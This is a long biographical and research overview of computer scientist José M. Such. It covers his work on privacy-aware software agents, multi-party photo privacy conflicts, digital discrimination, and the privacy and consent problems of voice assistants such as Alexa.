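# José M. Such: career and research, from privacy in software agents to AI assistants

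## Doctorate in Valencia: software agents that decide what to reveal (to 2012)

José M. Such is a computer scientist who works on the security, privacy and ethics of artificial intelligence. He is a research professor at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and heads the Human-centred AI Security, Ethics and Privacy (HASP) Lab at INGENIO, an institute in Valencia that CSIC runs with Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), according to INGENIO's profile *José Miguel Such Aparisi*.

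He first studied software agents, which are, in his sense, programs that act for a person, called the principal, and exchange messages with other programs or people. In a multi-agent system, several agents interact, often each for a different principal. In an online market, for example, one agent may bargain for the buyer and another for the seller. To do this, an agent has to hold facts about its principal, such as tastes, location or past purchases, and it often has to pass some of them on. Psychologists use "self-disclosure" to mean revealing personal information about oneself, and Such extended the term to agents that reveal information about their principals. The agents he studied during his doctorate were ordinary programs that used explicit rules and probabilities, not language models.

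Such took all his degrees at UPV. *Dr Jose M Such*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists a bachelor's degree in computer science, a master's in artificial intelligence, pattern recognition and digital image, and a doctorate in computer science, completed in 2011. Ana García-Fornes and Agustín Espinosa supervised the thesis, and he thanks them both in *Privacy and Self-disclosure in Multiagent Systems* (2011), a two-page abstract of the thesis in progress. The regional government, the Generalitat Valenciana, gave him a predoctoral fellowship. He belonged to the Computer Technology and Artificial Intelligence research group (GTI-IA), and Revista Nuve's *Investigadores que dejan huella en la sociedad, Vicent Botti* names Botti as its director. Botti co-wrote the work on identities, and Carles Sierra, from CSIC's artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona,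 co-wrote the work on disclosure. GTI-IA is now part of VRAIN, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began in April 2019, according to VRAIN's *Three Decades of AI Research*.

### The thesis and its secure platform

Such, Espinosa and García-Fornes (2013), in *A survey of privacy in multi-agent systems*, found that the field seldom considered privacy, and that the resulting applications invaded the privacy of the people they acted for. The survey, which came out in print in 2014, classifies threats to privacy using a scheme from the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Collection happens when one agent sends personal data to another, or when an eavesdropper intercepts it. Processing is what the recipient then does with the data, such as building a customer profile. Dissemination is passing the data on to somebody else. One of the survey's cases is Amazon, which in 2000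 charged customers different prices for the same DVDs. The company called this a price test and stopped when it became public.

In his thesis, Such deals with data collection and processing and leaves dissemination for later. *Enhancing privacy in Multi-agent Systems* (Such, 2012), his published summary of the thesis, describes a model for deciding what an agent should disclose and to whom, a secure platform for running agents, and a system of "partial identities" that makes it harder to connect the pieces of data an agent has already disclosed.

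The platform, Magentix, encrypted messages between agents with Kerberos, an established security protocol, and limited each agent to a subset of its principal's permissions. *A group-oriented secure multiagent platform* (Such, Alberola and colleagues, 2011) describes how it gave identities to users, agents and groups of agents, so an agent could prove who it was without naming its principal. But Magentix kept the record of which agent belonged to whom, and Such concedes in the 2011 abstract that this made the platform a privacy threat too. This matters in practice because the company that runs a market will usually run the platform underneath it, and has good reason to want profiles of its customers. His solution was to have outside organisations issue the identities.

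### Many regular identities, one permanent one

Informally, a partial identity is a pseudonym and some attributes that together distinguish one party from all the others in a given setting. A person's account on the music site Last.fm and their health service record are both partial identities. Having many of them helps privacy, because a seller who meets the same buyer under a new name each time cannot easily build a profile.

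But reputations become unreliable when sellers can use an unlimited number of names. A seller who has cheated can drop the old name and return with a clean record, which is called whitewashing. A seller can also offer the same goods under several names at once to raise the odds that a buyer picks one of them, which is a form of Sybil attack. In *Partial Identities as a Foundation for Trust and Reputation*, Such, Espinosa and colleagues (2011) wanted to prevent both without forcing everyone to trade under their real name.

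They did it by separating regular partial identities from permanent ones. An agent can hold any number of regular identities, but only one permanent identity in any given system. To get the permanent one, it has to show its principal's real identity to a designated provider outside the market. In the prototype, it did this with a digital certificate from Spain's electronic identity card or from the national mint. The provider keeps a record, so a principal who applies again gets the same permanent identity. Other agents can check whether a partner's identity is permanent, so a buyer can insist on a permanent identity before relying on a seller's reputation and still use a new regular identity for each of its own purchases.

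Neither the market nor the other agents learn the principal's real name. If an agent commits fraud under a regular identity, a court can order the provider that issued that identity to reveal what the agent showed to get it, which may be either the principal's real name or the permanent identity. If it is the permanent identity, the court must then get the name from the permanent provider. The providers can also vouch for a single fact, such as that a principal is over 18, without giving the date of birth.

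The protection covers only trust based on permanent identities, which are optional. Companies can also register, so a trader with two companies would presumably get two permanent identities. The scheme depends on providers keeping principals' identities secret. Such, García-Fornes and colleagues (2013), in *Magentix2*, acknowledge that a provider could collude with the platform or another agent to expose a principal. They suggest getting identities from several providers, which lowers the risk but does not remove it.

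Magentix2 was a complete redesign of the first platform, with partial identities built in. Each time an agent takes a new identity, the software creates new encryption keys for that identity. A group developed the platform, which did much more than protect privacy. VRAIN's *Agent platform for open multi-agent systems* lists 20 inventors, including García-Fornes, Botti and Espinosa but not Such, whose published contribution is the privacy support.

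To test whether changing names prevents profiling, Such and colleagues simulated a wine market with ten buyer agents and one seller. Each buyer had its own tastes (light and delicate wines, say, or anything dry from Portugal) and made 100 purchases. The seller recorded which wines each buyer accepted and refused, and trained a statistical classifier to predict its preferences. The classifier became less accurate as buyers changed their regular identity more often, with all three learning methods the team tried. Accuracy fell faster once a buyer made more than about 90 changes in 100 purchases, which suggests that users gain much less from changing names occasionally than from changing every time. Changing names also caused a delay that grew in proportion to the number of changes, so an agent could calculate it beforehand. The experiment assumed anonymous payment and delivery. With an ordinary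 credit card and a home address, the seller could connect the purchases whatever name the buyer used.

### Putting a number on a disclosure

New names limit what others can do with data once they have it. The disclosure model concerns the earlier decision of whether to share the data at all. Existing models compared the loss of privacy with a direct benefit, such as a faster web search in return for the user's location. Often there is no apparent benefit of this kind. A friend who tells you how he voted may gain nothing by it, now or later, yet people regularly share such things and build relationships by doing so.

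In *Self-disclosure Decision Making based on Intimacy and Privacy*, Such, Espinosa and colleagues (2012) therefore replaced the direct benefit with intimacy, which they define as the amount of information two agents have about each other. Sierra had already used a similar measure in a model of negotiation. The new model also relies on disclosure reciprocity, the finding in psychology that one person's disclosure encourages the other to disclose in turn.

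The agent describes its principal by a list of attributes, and for each attribute it holds a probability distribution over the possible values. It keeps a similar description of every other agent. It also keeps an estimate of what each of those agents knows about its own principal, and this estimate is the one that matters for privacy. The uncertainty in a distribution P is its Shannon entropy, in bits:

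H(P) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of the value v. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely. The uncertainty of a whole description is the average entropy of its attributes, and the information gain of a message is the amount by which that average falls when the message arrives.

Privacy loss needs a different measure, because it depends on how close the other agent has come to the truth. The model uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one distribution lies from another. If Q is the other agent's estimate and P is the truth, then

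KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(v) log₂ [q(v) / p(v)]

The loss on one attribute is the divergence before the message minus the divergence after it, multiplied by a sensitivity between 0 and 1 that the agent assigns to that attribute. The total loss is the sum over all attributes. It has to cover all of them because revealing one fact can allow the other agent to infer another. The agent then picks the message with the largest value of

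information gain − privacy loss

Suppose an agent is choosing which of two unrelated attributes to reveal, its principal's taste in music (jazz or rock) or voting preference (party A or party B). The true distribution for both is (0.75, 0.25), perhaps because the agent's own information is uncertain. The other agent has no information yet, so its estimates are (0.5, 0.5). The sensitivity is 0.2 for music and 0.9 for voting.

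Before any message, each attribute has an entropy of 1 bit. An honest disclosure lowers the entropy of the disclosed attribute by 0.189 bits, to 0.811, so the average gain over two attributes is 0.094 bits. The divergence from the truth falls from 0.208 bits to zero. Because the sensitivities differ, this drop leads to two very different losses.

| Attribute | Sensitivity | Information gain (bits) | Privacy loss (bits) | Gain minus loss |
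|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| Vote | 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.187 | −0.092 |

The agent therefore talks about music. The example also shows some oddities in the model. The gain is an average over the attributes while the loss is a sum, so with 100 unrelated attributes instead of two, the gain from any single disclosure would shrink to almost nothing and the agent would in effect choose the disclosure with the smallest loss. The rule also sets no minimum score, so after music, the vote is the best disclosure left even though its score is negative. Finally, because the formula divides by the true probability, the loss can become infinite when that probability is zero, as it is for every other date when the agent knows a date of birth for certain.

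The agent stops disclosing information to a partner if its balance with that partner, the information it has received minus the information it has given, falls below a set limit. This check is necessary because the rule above counts only the information the agent gives and assumes that a comparable amount will come back. *Privacy-intimacy tradeoff in self-disclosure* (Such, Espinosa and colleagues, 2011), a short first version of the model, states this assumption explicitly. The agent also compares a partner's claims with what it can observe about that partner, and gives less weight to claims from a partner who has proved unreliable.

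### The simulations

Such and colleagues tried the model on three kinds of agent, named after the privacy attitudes that the scholar Alan Westin had described in people. Unconcerned agents ignore privacy loss. Pragmatists follow the rule and the balance check, with a limit of −1 bit in the main runs. Fundamentalists do the same but also stop for good once they have lost 2 bits of privacy to a partner.

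The experiments used ten agents of each kind and 30 target agents. Every agent had ten attributes with ten possible values each. In each round an agent could choose one partner and disclose at most one attribute. The longest runs had 300 rounds, just enough for an agent to disclose every attribute to every target. The team repeated each experiment 100 times.

When targets answered every disclosure honestly, pragmatists reached the same intimacy as unconcerned agents and for most of the time lost much less privacy. Unconcerned agents had lost 10 times as much after 16 rounds, 5 times as much after 60, 3 times after 130, twice as much after 180 and 1.5 times after 220. The gap had closed by about 270 rounds, when both kinds had told nearly everything to everybody. The pragmatists' advantage came from the order in which they revealed things, so in a long enough relationship with a willing partner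 the model only delays the loss of privacy. Fundamentalists kept their privacy but ended up with less intimacy.

Pragmatists lost less, which is not very surprising because the program minimises the same quantity that the experiment measures. More interestingly, they gave up no intimacy to do so.

The team then made up to all 30 of the targets malicious. A malicious target ignored half of the disclosures it received and answered the other half with false data. Unconcerned agents lost the same amount of privacy however many targets were malicious. Pragmatists responded to poor returns by disclosing to other targets instead. In runs of 150 rounds with 1 to 28 malicious targets, they achieved more intimacy than unconcerned agents and lost less privacy. In runs of 300 rounds, they fell behind on intimacy once even one target was malicious.

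That last result understates how well the pragmatists did, because the model measures intimacy by adding up what an agent has received and what it has given away. An unconcerned agent therefore scores points for telling everything to a liar, while a pragmatist that breaks off contact does not, although most people would say the pragmatist made the better choice.

The best limit for the balance check depends on how many targets are malicious. With a limit of −0.1 bits, pragmatists reached the highest intimacy of all when there were few malicious targets, but they began to struggle at about 12 malicious targets out of 30. With a limit of −5 bits, they tolerated almost any imbalance and reached exactly the same intimacy as the unconcerned agents. They still lost less privacy than those agents because they kept choosing the attributes with the lowest privacy loss.

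In the main runs, an agent that checked up on another always saw the correct distribution for the attribute, an advantage people rarely have. Such and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by adding random errors to the observations. Small errors changed little. With the largest errors, pragmatists could no longer pick out the malicious targets and reached the same intimacy as unconcerned agents, though they again lost much less privacy. As a next step, Such and colleagues proposed that an agent that has caught a partner lying should keep talking and send false data back, or "lie to liars".

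Such and colleagues hoped that such software might one day advise people on what to share on social networks, or even do some of the sharing for them. The simulations do not show whether that would work, because honest targets were programmed to reciprocate every time and no people took part. Reciprocity between people may well be weaker or slower, and it may depend on who is asking. Representing sensitivity as a fixed number is also too simple. The article cites a study in which people of above-average weight regarded their weight as more sensitive than lighter people did. When two people exchange the same fact, the disclosure can therefore be much more sensitive for one than for the other, and the model gives an agent no way to estimate how sensitive it is for its partner.

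*Anonymity, intimacy and self-disclosure in social media*, an online experiment from 2016, found that people disclose less as the content becomes more intimate, both on social media and face to face. This fits an agent that holds back its most sensitive attributes, but it does not show whether the other person would reciprocate, as the model assumes when estimating intimacy.

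## Lancaster and the first years at King's: privacy shared between people (2012 to 2020)

Such became a lecturer at Lancaster University in 2012. He moved to King's College London as a senior lecturer in 2016 and became a reader, the rank below professor, in 2018, according to his King's profile. He also directed the King's Cybersecurity Centre, which holds the title of Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, grant this title to recognise the quality and scale of a university's research. Such's earlier centre, Security Lancaster, held the same title, according to his author profile at The Conversation.

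In his thesis, each agent protected one person's data. At Lancaster he turned to multi-party privacy, the privacy of data that concerns several people who may disagree about sharing it. The usual example is a group photo, but King's College London's *Multiuser Privacy* also lists cloud computing and smart homes. On the large social networks, the person who uploaded a photo chose who could see it, and the others in the picture had no say.

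### Finding a compromise over a photo

*Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such and Criado, 2015) describes a program that mediates between people who disagree about who should see a photo they appear in together. In the paper's example, Charlie, Dan, Eve and Frank might see a photo of Alice and Bob. Alice wants to share it with her friends except Eve, which leaves Charlie and Dan, while Bob wants all four to see it.

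Alice and Bob sort their contacts into different groups, so the program first converts each person's settings into a yes or no for every possible viewer. Alice's and Bob's answers differ for Eve and Frank. The program holds the photo back and estimates how willing Alice and Bob each are to give way.

The estimate uses tie strength, a measure of how close two people are, from 0 (no relationship) to 5 (best friends). Existing tools can work this out from social media data. The program calculates two quantities from it:

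- **Sensitivity (S)** is how private the photo seems to be for that person. In each of the person's groups, the program finds the weakest tie that still gets access, and then averages these thresholds. Someone who shares only with close friends gets a high S.
- **Importance (I)** is how much the decision about a particular viewer matters to that person. It is the difference between the person's tie to the viewer and the threshold in the viewer's group. If the viewer is in none of the groups, S replaces the threshold.

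The willingness to give way is then

½ × [(5 − I)/(5 + I) + (5 − S)/(5 + S)]

which lies between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as high. Alice's weakest tie with access is Dan, at 2, so her S is 2. Her tie to Eve is 1, so I is 1, and her willingness to let Eve see the photo is ½ × (4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55.

| Viewer | Alice's wish | Alice's willingness to give way | Bob's wish | Bob's willingness to give way | Proposal |
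|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | No | 0.55 (high) | Yes | 0.38 (low) | Share |
| Frank | No | 0.43 (low) | Yes | 0.67 (high) | Do not share |

Bob's figures here are calculated from the published definitions. Such and Criado print 0.34 and 0.71, the values you get if you merge Bob's two groups into one, but the proposal is the same either way.

When only one side is unwilling to give way, that side decides. Eve is Bob's best friend, so she gets to see the photo, while Frank, who has no tie to Alice, does not. When people on both sides are unwilling, the program proposes not to share, on the assumption that friends do not want to harm each other. When everybody is willing to give way, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote in a tie. Alice and Bob can still reject the proposal and negotiate by themselves.

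The estimate of importance is open to question. Alice specifically excluded Eve, but the program treats this as a mild preference because the two are not close. A former partner or an employer can also be a weak tie, and these may be the people someone most wants to keep from seeing a photo.

To test the method, Such and Criado asked 50 people to imagine themselves in ten photos each, which gave 500 cases. The participants chose who should see each photo. They then learned that others in the picture disagreed about one viewer, and said whether they would give way. The method predicted their answers more often than three simpler rules: the uploader decides, the majority decides, or any one person can veto. The veto rule came second, so people often accepted an objection, but not always. The disagreements were invented, however, and people may find it harder or easier to give way to a real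 friend.

### RePriCo and the survey of real conflicts

EPSRC funded further work through RePriCo (Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media), which Such led. The project aimed to learn how people negotiate over shared items and to build software that proposes solutions they would accept. UKRI's project record, *RePriCo*, lists awards of £98,676 for June 2015 to September 2016 and £37,668 for April 2017 to January 2018, after the project had moved with him to King's. Microsoft promised a researcher, the security company SBL was to explore commercial uses, and Egress, which had a tool for sharing data securely, was to help test whether the results applied outside social media. Google separately gave $15,000.

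The project's main result was a collection of more than 1,000 real conflicts. For *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2017), Such, Porter and colleagues surveyed people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They asked each participant about their most recent conflict so that people would not just pick the most dramatic one. Of the 1,080 people who replied, the team kept 1,033: 496 who had uploaded a disputed photo and 537 "co-owners", who had been unhappy about a photo someone else had shared.

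Most of the conflicts were mild, with about 70% of each group rating theirs 1 or 2 on a five-point severity scale. They arose mainly between people who knew each other well, as family and friends made up over 80% of the relationships in the photos. Drinking was the most common topic among participants who named one.

About 90% of uploaders had not sought permission or feedback before posting, though a third of all uploaders later regretted this. 53% of the co-owners never complained, most often because they did not want to upset anyone.

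In about 75% of cases, the uploader removed the photo or nobody did anything. Removal settled all 338 conflicts in which it happened, but about two thirds of the conflicts in which nobody acted remained unsettled. Only 12 of the 1,033 participants reported that somebody had restricted who could see the photo, the kind of compromise that Such and Criado's program proposes. The team suspects that many did not know about the alternatives, though it could also be that people do not want these compromises.

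Uploaders considered 86% of conflicts resolved, compared with 54% for co-owners. Much of that gap comes from co-owners who kept quiet, since uploaders rarely learn about those conflicts. Co-owners who did complain considered 74% resolved. The two groups also described different photos, so the survey cannot show how often two people disagree about whether the same conflict is resolved.

The survey gave only limited support to Such's starting hypothesis for RePriCo, that the strength of a relationship would significantly influence how people negotiate. Close and distant relationships appeared at every level of severity. The only apparent link between closeness and how people responded was that they mostly blocked, unfriended or stopped speaking to people they were not close to.

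The study also exposed a difficulty for any automatic mediator, which has to identify whose agreement is needed. One person objected to a photo taken through the cracked windscreen of his car, although he was not in it. Parents objected to pictures of their children. Recognising the faces in these photos would not identify the people who objected. The cases are publicly available as the *Photo Privacy Conflicts Dataset*.

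### ELVIRA, an agent that explains its recommendation

The survey also showed that a recommendation would have to persuade people who saw the same conflict differently. Francesca Mosca worked on this problem in her doctoral project at King's, which she outlines in *Value-Aligned and Explainable Agents for Collective Decision Making*. Mosca, Such and McBurney (2020) presented an early design in *Towards a Value-driven Explainable Agent for Collective Privacy*. That design led to *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021).

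Each person in a photo has an ELVIRA agent. The agent needs to know the person's preferred audience, whether they would rather share too widely or too narrowly, and how they rank four kinds of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Mosca and Such interpret these values as follows:

- **Openness to change** favours a compromise that nobody had initially proposed.
- **Conservation** favours the most private option.
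- **Self-transcendence** favours what somebody else wants.
- **Self-enhancement** favours getting one's own way.

The agents consider each person's preferred audience and one compromise, each with either the original photo or an edited version, such as one with a face blurred. For every option, an agent calculates its user's utility, or how much the user gains or loses. It weights each potential viewer by their closeness to the user divided by the number of links between them in the network, so a close friend matters more than a friend of a friend. Including people the user wanted to reach raises the utility, and leaving them out lowers it. Including anyone else raises or lowers it depending on whether the user would rather share too widely or too narrowly.

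The agent then scores the option on values. The principal's top value is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The agent adds the points if the option promotes the value and subtracts them if the option goes against it. It then multiplies this total by the utility.

The uploader's agent adds up everyone's scores and picks the best option. It checks whether another option has a higher score, whether one with an equal score does better on values, and whether anyone is likely to refuse. The explanation is also based on these checks. In one example, Kay wants a wider audience than Dan and Zoe, and ELVIRA recommends Zoe's choice, the most private of the three. The explanation Kay receives is that her choice could harm the others, would not make them happy and would not preserve everyone's privacy.

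Multiplying the two scores gives a positive result when an option is both bad for somebody's utility and against their values, because both scores are negative. The longer journal version, *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), corrects this by making the result negative.

Mosca and Such first simulated 500 conflicts among three people on each of three real portions of Facebook's network. They compared ELVIRA with an agent that considered only utility, an agent that considered only values, and Facebook's rule that the uploader decides. ELVIRA achieved somewhat less utility than the utility-only agent and did somewhat worse on values than the values-only agent, but it avoided the large losses that each of them had on the other measure.

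They then recruited 321 people online and analysed the answers of the 233 who passed the attention checks. Each participant used one of the four systems and judged its recommendations in six conflicts with two invented people. Participants were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those based on utility alone or on the Facebook rule, but the differences were small (effect sizes of 0.13 and 0.22). ELVIRA did not differ significantly from the agent that considered only values.

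ELVIRA's clearest advantage was in satisfaction, where it was the only system with a positive average on every question. But several questions were about whether the output made clear how the tool worked, and only ELVIRA gave a full explanation. The result is therefore stronger evidence for providing an explanation than for ELVIRA's method of choosing an audience.

ELVIRA also assumes that everyone cooperates and that the agents share what they know. *PACCART* (2023), which presents a different agent for the same problem, notes that people therefore cannot conceal their privacy preferences from each other. Kay's explanation, for instance, lists what Dan and Zoe each wanted. These preferences can be sensitive, since refusing to let a particular relative see a photo reveals something about that relationship. Unlike the agents in Such's thesis, ELVIRA's agents do not weigh this kind of disclosure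 before making it.

### Privacy and autonomous systems

In *Privacy and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Such extends the questions of his thesis to driverless cars, drones, robots and personal assistants. He argues that no single definition of privacy covers all the threats from these systems. His account covers keeping data confidential, having a choice about its use, and managing relationships by deciding what to tell whom. It also includes contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting.

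Autonomy adds to the usual risks because a system may start collecting data its designers never planned for. A car that recognises its owner's face could also recognise pedestrians, and it might take its passengers home past the shops of a paying advertiser. Such also warns that a system that knows a lot about someone can manipulate them better.

He recommends building privacy into systems from the start, making them more transparent and giving them explicit norms. For example, a norm could permit a car to share its location with the emergency services after a crash. But transparency can conflict with privacy, because showing how a system reached a decision may reveal the personal data it used. He also wants regulation, since companies may otherwise have little incentive to adopt these measures. Some critics consider compulsory privacy protection paternalistic. Such replies that people often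 choose without knowing what will happen to their data, and that companies can design interfaces to make them disclose more.

Such also argues that autonomous systems could protect privacy. An assistant could negotiate over shared photos, detect violations or switch off a hidden camera in a rented flat. It could also decide for itself what to disclose and refuse to send data to its manufacturer. He sees a danger in this, because the same system might keep people from seeing their own data.

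This is a position paper without experiments, and researchers are still working on the problems it raises. *ARIEL*, the framework in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), bases an agent's decisions on its user's earlier ones and is meant to ask the user when those are not enough to decide. *PiSAs* (2026), a test for agents that serve several users, separately counts information that is inappropriate for the task and information that reaches an agent that should not have it.

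### DADD: discrimination by automated systems

In 2017, Such also warned that autonomous systems might use personal data to discriminate. From August 2018 to May 2022 he led DADD (Discovering and Attesting Digital Discrimination), another EPSRC project, with six co-investigators, including Criado and Mark Coté. King's lists the team and dates in its entry for *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020). The project combined technical, legal and social research, and the machine-learning company BigML joined it for a workshop in 2019.

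*Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) defines discrimination as unfair or unequal treatment of people because of certain characteristics, and examines how it relates to bias, which is not always clear. DADD's best-documented result concerns bias in language. The team used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related uses lie close together. They looked for the evaluative words closest to a concept in each community and grouped them by meaning, whereas earlier methods needed a list of suspected biases, such as links between gender and particular jobs.

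The DADD team found that posts on The Red Pill, a Reddit forum, associated women with words about physical appearance and men with words such as "visionary" and "tactician". The team also found religious bias on a forum about atheism and ethnic bias on one for supporters of Donald Trump. These associations describe how a community writes, and do not by themselves show that a program trained on its posts would treat anyone unfairly.

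Criado, Ferrer and Such (2021) returned to explicit norms in *Attesting Digital Discrimination Using Norms*. They expressed rules against discrimination in a form that a program can check, and wrote an algorithm that tests whether a machine-learning system breaks them. They wanted to let people without technical training examine such systems, although someone still has to decide which differences in treatment the norms should forbid.

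## Voice assistants at King's: users, consent and app developers (2019 to 2024)

At King's, Such began studying voice assistants like Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. Like the agents in his thesis, these assistants act for a person and hold data about that person, but large companies run them and outside developers supply many of their functions. Such became a full professor in 2021, according to INGENIO.

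### From the speaker to an outside developer

A smart speaker listens constantly for a "wake word" such as "Alexa" but records only after detecting it. McClure (2026), in *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening*, describes current devices the same way. The speaker sends the recorded request to the company's cloud, where software turns it into text, interprets it and chooses an app to handle it. Amazon calls these voice apps "skills", and Google called its own "actions".

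Abdi, Seymour and colleagues explain in *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023) that the app runs in the cloud or on a server the developer controls, not on the speaker. The app's answer goes back through the company's cloud, which converts it into speech for the speaker to play.

Personal data can leak at several points along this route. The speaker may mistake ordinary conversation for the wake word and record it. The company receives everything the person says after the wake word, even when the request is for a third-party app. The app's developer can get data from the company with the user's permission, by linking the user's account with another service, or by having the app ask for it in conversation. In the last case, the company cannot check whether the developer declared that it would collect the data. Developers can also change how an app responds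 after the company has approved it.

A request can even reach the wrong app, because several apps may have the same name. In *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) found the name "Cat Facts" 171 times in Amazon's English-language stores, and 968 apps that shared both a name and a developer with another app in the same store. They suspect that some developers reuse names to raise the odds that Alexa picks one of their apps, which is the kind of Sybil attack that Such's permanent identities were meant to prevent.

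### SAIS, REPHRAIN and a tool for the regulator

Such led Secure AI Assistants (SAIS), a project of King's College London and Imperial College London. King's *EPSRC awards £1.5m funding to King's-led Secure AI Assistants research* (2020) names Microsoft, Humley and Hospify as partners. A fourth company, Mycroft, appears in King's *Secure AI Assistants (SAIS)*, which dates the project from June 2020 to November 2024. It gives the amount as £1,155,316, which may be King's own share of the £1.5m.

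SAIS aimed to study attacks on the whole system, including the AI models, the developers and the users, and to cover negligence as well as malice. It also aimed to specify how an assistant should behave in a form that software can check, so that a monitor could detect deviations. This continued Such's earlier work with explicit norms. The third aim was to develop explanations of security with the people who would use them.

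In October 2020, the public funder UKRI announced REPHRAIN, the National Research Centre on Privacy, Harm Reduction and Adversarial Influence Online. The University of Bristol led the centre, which had £8.6 million for its first three years, according to REPHRAIN. The other founding members were King's, Edinburgh, Bath and University College London. The centre studied how to protect people from harms such as disinformation and loss of privacy without shutting them out of digital life. Such led King's part, co-led one of the centre's three missions and sat on its strategic board, according to his REPHRAIN profile. King's received £651,980 and focused on how personal data is harvested and how to make AI explainable, according to King's College London's *REPHRAIN*. The centre's second phase ended in March 2026.

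The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave Such a grant to build a tool that compares the data a voice app requests with what its privacy policy tells users. He describes the project in the ICO's *Three new privacy innovation projects launched* (2020). Jide Edu, a doctoral student in Such's group, worked on the project and led the SkillVet study. His co-authors were Such, Xavier Ferrer-Aran from the DADD team and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil, a security researcher at King's and IMDEA Networks in Spain.

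In July 2020, the team collected 199,295 listings from Amazon's stores in 11 countries. Removing duplicates left 112,029 apps. SkillVet uses machine learning to find the relevant statements in a privacy policy and match them to the permissions the app requests. A policy that says the app uses the device's address to find nearby aircraft is rated "complete". One that mentions only "certain personally identifiable information" is rated "partial". If the policy is missing or does not mention the data, the rating is "broken".

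SAIS's *Improving transparency in AI Assistants* found complete disclosure in 57% of the apps that asked for permissions, partial disclosure in 18% and broken disclosure in 25%. The team reported 675 apps to Amazon, and 356 of them later stopped posing a threat. The ratings cover what developers disclose but not what they do with the data, because researchers cannot inspect the code as it runs. An app rated complete can still ask for more permissions than it needs.

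### Which flows of data people accept

Users may reject a practice even when the developer discloses it, so Noura Abdi and Xiao Zhan, two more doctoral students in the group, led a survey of what people consider acceptable. Zhan's doctorate was on security and privacy norms for AI assistants, and Abdi's was on easy-to-use privacy tools for them. Such and Kopo Ramokapane, a former member of the group who had moved to Bristol, worked with them. *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2021) reports the survey, which they based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

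The theory breaks each flow of information into five parts. One of the survey's scenarios concerns a person who orders an Uber through a voice assistant:

| Part of the flow | In this scenario |
|---|---|
| Sender | The voice assistant |
| Recipient | The provider of the ride app |
| Subject | The person who orders the ride |
| Type of data | Home address |
| Condition | The app uses the address to send a driver, and the person can review or delete it |

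Changing any one part may break a norm. If the recipient is an advertising agency, for example, the flow is different even though the address is the same. The theory therefore does not sort data into "private" and "public". It also applies to new devices. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), an earlier survey that used the same method, gives the example of a toaster that starts sending data to the cloud, which creates new flows.

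Abdi and colleagues kept the sender and subject fixed and varied the other three parts. They wrote 120 scenarios covering 15 types of data, from weather updates to bank details. The recipients included partners, neighbours, Amazon or Google, app providers, advertisers and the police. Of the 2,017 people who completed the survey, the team analysed responses from 1,738, of whom 879 used a voice assistant and 859 did not. Each person rated 24 scenarios on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable.

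The recipient influenced the answers most. When the recipient was another person, the type of data was the next most important factor, and closer relationships made a flow more acceptable. When it was an organisation, the conditions mattered more than the type of data. Age and general concern about privacy had some effect, but less than the details of the flow. Users and non-users of assistants gave similar answers.

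The team also searched the answers for simple rules that held across many scenarios. For flows to organisations, it found six:

| Flow to an organisation | Judged unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Any data to an advertising agency | 86% |
| Any data to an app that has no need for it | 80% |
| Any data with no stated purpose or condition | 78% |
| Bank details | 76% |
| Video call data | 75% |
| Contacts | 72% |
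| All flows to organisations | about 65% |

The last row is calculated from the published measure of how far each rule exceeds the overall rate. It shows that people objected to most data flows anyway, so the rule about contacts adds little, while the rules about advertisers and unrelated apps add much more. People were far more willing to share data with an app that needed it to function, and they rated such apps as more acceptable recipients than Amazon or Google.

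Abdi and colleagues suggest that assistants block the least acceptable flows by default and learn each user's exceptions over time. They prefer this to adding more settings because earlier research, including a 2019 study by Abdi, Ramokapane and Such, found that people were unlikely to configure such controls themselves.

The survey measured stated preferences about imagined situations, and people may behave differently at home. Participants were more accepting when they could review or delete their data, yet Abdi and colleagues note that users rarely seem to do so. The survey also assumed that the data concerned only the speaker, but a request can reveal something about a partner or a guest, which is the multi-party problem Such had studied with photos. Abdi and Zhan later addressed part of this gap with Frik and colleagues in *Who Cares?*, a survey of 761 people in the United States on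 owners' and bystanders' privacy around smart home devices.

### Saying yes aloud

Alexa originally sent people to a phone app to approve a request for data, but Amazon later let them approve requests by voice. In Amazon's example, a person asks an app called Ride Hailer for a car. The app says it needs the person's name, location and mobile number, Alexa asks for permission, and the person answers "I approve" or "no".

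This is convenient, but it may not amount to informed consent. European data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), Seymour, Coté and Such list four problems that they had identified a year earlier:

- The person has eight seconds to answer, which puts them under pressure.
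- Speech is slow, so Alexa can convey only a little information in a usable way.
- Withdrawing consent takes a different route from giving it.
- Alexa's own questions and the outside app's words sound the same, so a person cannot tell who is speaking.

The last problem matters because many users believe Amazon makes all the apps. Someone who does not know an outside company is involved cannot give informed consent to share data with it. The person who answers may also not be the one whose data the app requests.

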